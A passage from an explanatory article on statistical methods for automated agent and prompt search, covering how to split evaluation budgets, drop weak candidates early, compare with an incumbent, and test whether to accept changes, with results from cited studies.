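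Few teams would collect that many labels for a gain of this size, and they may not need to. If switching costs nothing and adds no risk, the team should deploy the new agent whenever its expected accuracy is higher, even if the difference is far from statistically significant. The correction matters when switching is expensive, because a gain of 27 points might justify the expense and a gain of 4 might not.

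## Can the search be run so that luck wins less often?

To find a better agent, rather than just correct the winner's score after the search, a team can divide its evaluations differently among the candidates or set a stricter rule for accepting changes. The first approach helps in theory and in several experiments, while the evidence for stricter rules is mixed.

### Labels and runs

Labeling a question takes a specialist's time, but the same label can be used to score every candidate. A run, in which one agent answers one question, takes computing time, and each candidate needs its own run on every question. With 30 candidates and 88 questions, the running example needs 88 labels but 30 × 88 = 2,640 runs.

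Searches tend to add candidates instead of labels because another candidate takes 88 runs and no human work, while another label takes a specialist's time and 30 more runs. Writing a candidate also takes little compute, at least in prompt search. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) found that evaluating prompts used 97% of the input tokens and writing them only 3%.

The table shows four ways to spend 2,640 runs when true accuracies vary by s = 5 points.

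| Candidates | Questions, one label each | True gain, weak labels | Inflation, weak labels | True gain, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88 | 3.8 points | 23.4 points | 7.0 points |
| 15 | 176 | 4.3 points | 13.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 264 | 4.4 points | 9.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 5 | 528 | 4.1 points | 4.2 points | 5.3 points |

With weak labels, testing ten candidates on 264 questions each produces a slightly better agent than testing 30 on 88 each, with less than half the score inflation. With an answer key, testing 30 candidates on 88 questions each is already close to the best split.

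The figures assume that the candidates existed before the test, that their errors are independent and normally distributed, and that writing a candidate takes no resources. They also don't account for learning. When a search builds on its earlier designs, having fewer candidates gives it fewer chances to improve on a good one.

The larger sets need up to six times as many labels. A team that can't get more than 88 labels can use extra runs only to test more candidates, which helps little. With 7,920 runs, testing 90 candidates on 88 weakly labelled questions would give a true gain of 4.6 points, while testing 30 candidates on 264 questions would give 5.9.

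Experiments have not yet found the best split between candidates and questions. Hu and Tang divided 256 answers per round between the two in their instruction-rewriting loops. In one sweep on TREC, with two runs per split, the gains were 16.7, 13.9, 24.2 and 14.6 points for 1, 2, 8 and 16 candidates per round. The best result was in the middle, as theory suggests, but the differences between splits were no larger than the variation between runs.

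### Dropping weak candidates early

An equal split uses as many runs on poor candidates as on promising ones. The search could instead test 30 candidates on 44 weakly labelled questions, then test the best five on 264 more. This also takes 2,640 runs, but the average true gain rises to about 5.2 points, with inflation of about 9 points. The two rounds need 308 labels in total.

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after slot machines with unknown payouts. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, a 2023 paper, applies it to prompt search, with each prompt as an arm and each test on a random example as a pull. One of its methods, successive rejects, drops the lowest-scoring prompt after each phase.

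*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes successive halving, which drops the worse half of the candidates after each round and divides the budget equally among the rounds. With 30 candidates and 2,640 runs, there are five rounds of about 528 runs. Each candidate gets 17 questions in the first round, and the two finalists have each answered 514 by the end. The method therefore saves runs but can need far more labels than the original 88.

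*GAAPO* (2025), a prompt optimizer that offers successive halving, warns that halving can discard good prompts early because scores on small subsets vary so much. With 17 weak labels, a candidate 10 points better than average would fall in the worse half about 35% of the time. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends successive halving to candidates whose scores differ in how noisy they are, as happens with complementary labels.

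Racing drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows that it is worse than its rivals. This protects good candidates but saves few evaluations if the test rarely detects a difference. With weak labels and independent errors, a test at the 5% level would need about 1,000 questions to have an even chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy between two agents, compared with about 190 with an answer key. In the running example, a race would therefore drop hardly any candidates within 88 questions.

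*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared halving and racing with fixed amounts of testing. Language models wrote algorithms for problems such as packing bins and planning routes, and every method had the same evaluation budget. Halving and racing examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as a method that tested each one on every problem. Racing had the best average rank on held-out problems in 8 of 14 comparisons. It ranked in the top two in 13 comparisons according to the paper's text, but in 10 according to its table. No fixed amount of testing did well everywhere.

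The advantage may be smaller for weakly scored agents. In bin packing, an initial set of candidates ranked in the same order on every test problem, so a few problems were enough to drop most of them. The budget also didn't count writing the extra candidates.

In prompt search, racing has saved evaluations without finding better prompts. Zehle and colleagues test prompts on blocks of questions and drop a prompt when enough others beat it in a paired t-test. They use a lenient 20% significance level and do not correct for the number of tests, because a correction would make early elimination rarer. Racing saved 44% of evaluations on average. With the full token budget, the version without racing scored slightly higher on both tasks they tried (89.2% against 88.8%, and 75.0% against 73.7%), but the differences were within the variation between runs.

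More testing also has diminishing returns. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, a 2024 study of prompt selection, found that increasing the budget at first greatly improved the chance of finding a prompt at least 95% as good as the best in the pool, but that the benefit then tapered off. It suggests starting with a modest budget and stopping when more testing brings little improvement.

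None of these methods makes the winner's score unbiased. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that the winner's average score is still too high under successive halving. The winner therefore needs an audit on questions the search did not use.

### Comparing with the incumbent

Testing a candidate and the incumbent on the same questions removes the luck they share. With an answer key, only questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the measured gain. If q is the share of such questions and Δ is the true gain, the variance of the measured gain over n questions is (q − Δ²)/n. In Hu and Tang's loops, q − Δ² was between about 0.03 and 0.2. On 88 questions, that gives a standard error of 2 to 5 points, compared with 7.5 for the difference between two independent scores near 50%. In the earlier weak-label example where wrong answers coincide by chance,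 pairing reduces the standard error only from 17.5 to 16.7 points.

*HERO* (2026), a prompt optimizer for program generation, combines pairing with adaptive testing. It compares four new prompts with the current one on the same 50 examples, then assigns two more batches of 50 where they seem most useful. It accepts the best prompt only if the estimated improvement exceeds one point. At the noise levels Hu and Tang measured, a paired difference on 50 examples has a standard error of 2.4 to 6.3 points, so a one-point threshold would stop few lucky changes.

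Scoring the incumbent again on new questions gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy, but it may not improve the search. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a simple search that makes random changes to a string of N bits and keeps those that score at least as well. The score counts the ones before the first zero, but sometimes a bit flips just before scoring.

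Earlier work showed that if the search rescores the incumbent at every comparison, it stays efficient only when errors affect at most about (log N)/N² of the evaluations. Antipov and Doerr prove that if the incumbent keeps its first score, the search can tolerate errors in a constant share of evaluations. Each rescoring gives the incumbent another chance to score too low and lose to a worse candidate, while a first score that is too high lasts only until the search finds a candidate that is really that good. The theorem doesn't apply directly to agent scores, because every one of them contains some error.

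Hu and Tang saw a similar pattern in one small experiment on TREC with 64 questions. When they drew new questions and rescored the incumbent every round, the loop accepted 33 rewrites over three runs, compared with 16 when they reused questions. Of the accepted rewrites, 39% were harmful with new questions and 25% with reused ones, but this difference was not significant. The final gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. The runs with new questions also had fewer valid candidates per round.

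### Tests for accepting a change

The usual rule, called greedy acceptance, is to accept any positive measured gain. Several stricter rules require more evidence.

McNemar's test counts the questions that only the candidate gets right (wins) and those that only the incumbent gets right (losses). If the two are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to be a win or a loss. The test accepts the candidate if at least that many wins would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Five wins and no losses are enough, since their probability is 1/32, but four wins and no losses are not.

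*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop at any time. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each question where the candidate and the incumbent score differently, bets half its wealth that the candidate wins. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The search accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins or a longer run with some losses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

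Because the bet is fixed, small improvements can fail no matter how many questions the search uses. Wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins at least 63% of the questions on which the two agents' scores differ. With independent errors and weak labels, a candidate would need an accuracy of about 65% to do that against a 45% incumbent. A 55% candidate would usually lose its stake, even though it is 10 points more accurate than the incumbent.

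The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so false acceptances can still build up over a long search. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides a single 5% error allowance among all the tests in a run. The kth test gets 5%/(k(k + 1)), so the tenth gets about 0.045%.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated search for the settings of a numerical method. A simple filter accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while their method accepted none in 2,000 runs. The final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but their method used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also accepted no useless or harmful changes, and it used fewer evaluations than their method. In another simulation, where some useful changes had small effects, their method accepted 5.0 useful changes per run, compared with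 5.4 for separate tests, and needed 20% more comparisons.

Hu and Tang's Bayes threshold uses their formula to shrink measured gains, with μ and s taken from a pilot run. The search accepts the best candidate only if both its measured gain and its shrunk gain are positive. In tests of single decisions, the rule still worked well when the pilot used a different model on the same task, but it did no better than McNemar's test when the pilot came from another task.

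Under the last rule, the search chooses a candidate using half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. In the running example, the best of 30 candidates on 44 weakly labelled questions would be only 2.8 points better than average. If the incumbent is an average agent, the chosen candidate would beat it on the second half about 54% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

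### Results over whole searches

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, with 40 reused questions to decide which changes to accept and 120 others to check them. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the search could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the check questions. PACE removed the harmful instruction and accepted no other changes. For the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. For the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

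A McNemar-style test on a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in this experiment, so the benefit came from requiring evidence, not from the betting method. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of which brought no gain, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed near its starting level.

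Hu and Tang's pre-registered study was less favourable to strict rules. It compared the three rules other than PACE with greedy acceptance, using eight runs for each combination of rule, model and task. The table shows the gain on held-out questions, in percentage points, after searches with 16 selection questions.

| Rule | TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77, 1.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Rewrites accepted in 32 runs |
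|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 69 |
| McNemar | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Choose, then confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 31 |
| Bayes threshold | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 50 |

On average, the Bayes threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and choosing then confirming ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. Given these results, the Bayes threshold is unlikely to bring a large overall benefit in searches of this kind. With 64 questions, the average gains were 9.3 points for greedy acceptance, 8.6 for choosing then confirming, 8.1 for the Bayes threshold and 7.7 for McNemar's test.

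In smaller exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also tried a betting test that adjusted its stakes. It accepted nothing with 16 questions. With 64 questions on TREC, it gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model and 5.9 with the 7B model, compared with 17.8 and 15.4 for greedy acceptance.

Yet the stricter rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions, each on freshly drawn questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while PACE raised it by 0.02 and the Bayes threshold by 0.28. The Bayes threshold helped mainly because it accepted changes less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%.

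### A lucky incumbent as a hidden threshold

Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance does better in whole searches because reusing questions already makes it stricter. With 16 questions, luck inflated the incumbent's score by an average of 13.6 points in later rounds, so a candidate without the same luck would have to be almost 14 points better to match it. A further test would block more real improvements without stopping many more harmful changes.

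This could also explain why Shawn's greedy searches accepted so many useless changes. If the incumbent had kept its score on the 40 questions, each acceptance would have raised the score by at least 2.5 points, and 20 acceptances by at least 50, without any real gain. Shawn's searches almost certainly rescored the incumbent each round, which would have removed much of the hidden threshold. In that case, PACE supplied a threshold that greedy acceptance lacked.

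Other evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it. In searches where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out questions, the share that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that was better on held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%. This suggests that the incumbent's lucky score kept real improvements from being recognized, but most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison, and may have been noise. The share that improved by more than 1.8 points fell to 2.3%, close to the 1.7% that appeared better.

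The stricter rules may also have failed for simpler reasons. With 16 questions, passing McNemar's test requires a measured gain of at least 31 points, so the test would block most useful rewrites even if luck had not inflated the incumbent's score. The choose-then-confirm rule has only eight questions for each step. The Bayes threshold did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run. Nobody has yet compared the same rules with and without rescoring the incumbent, which would separate these explanations.
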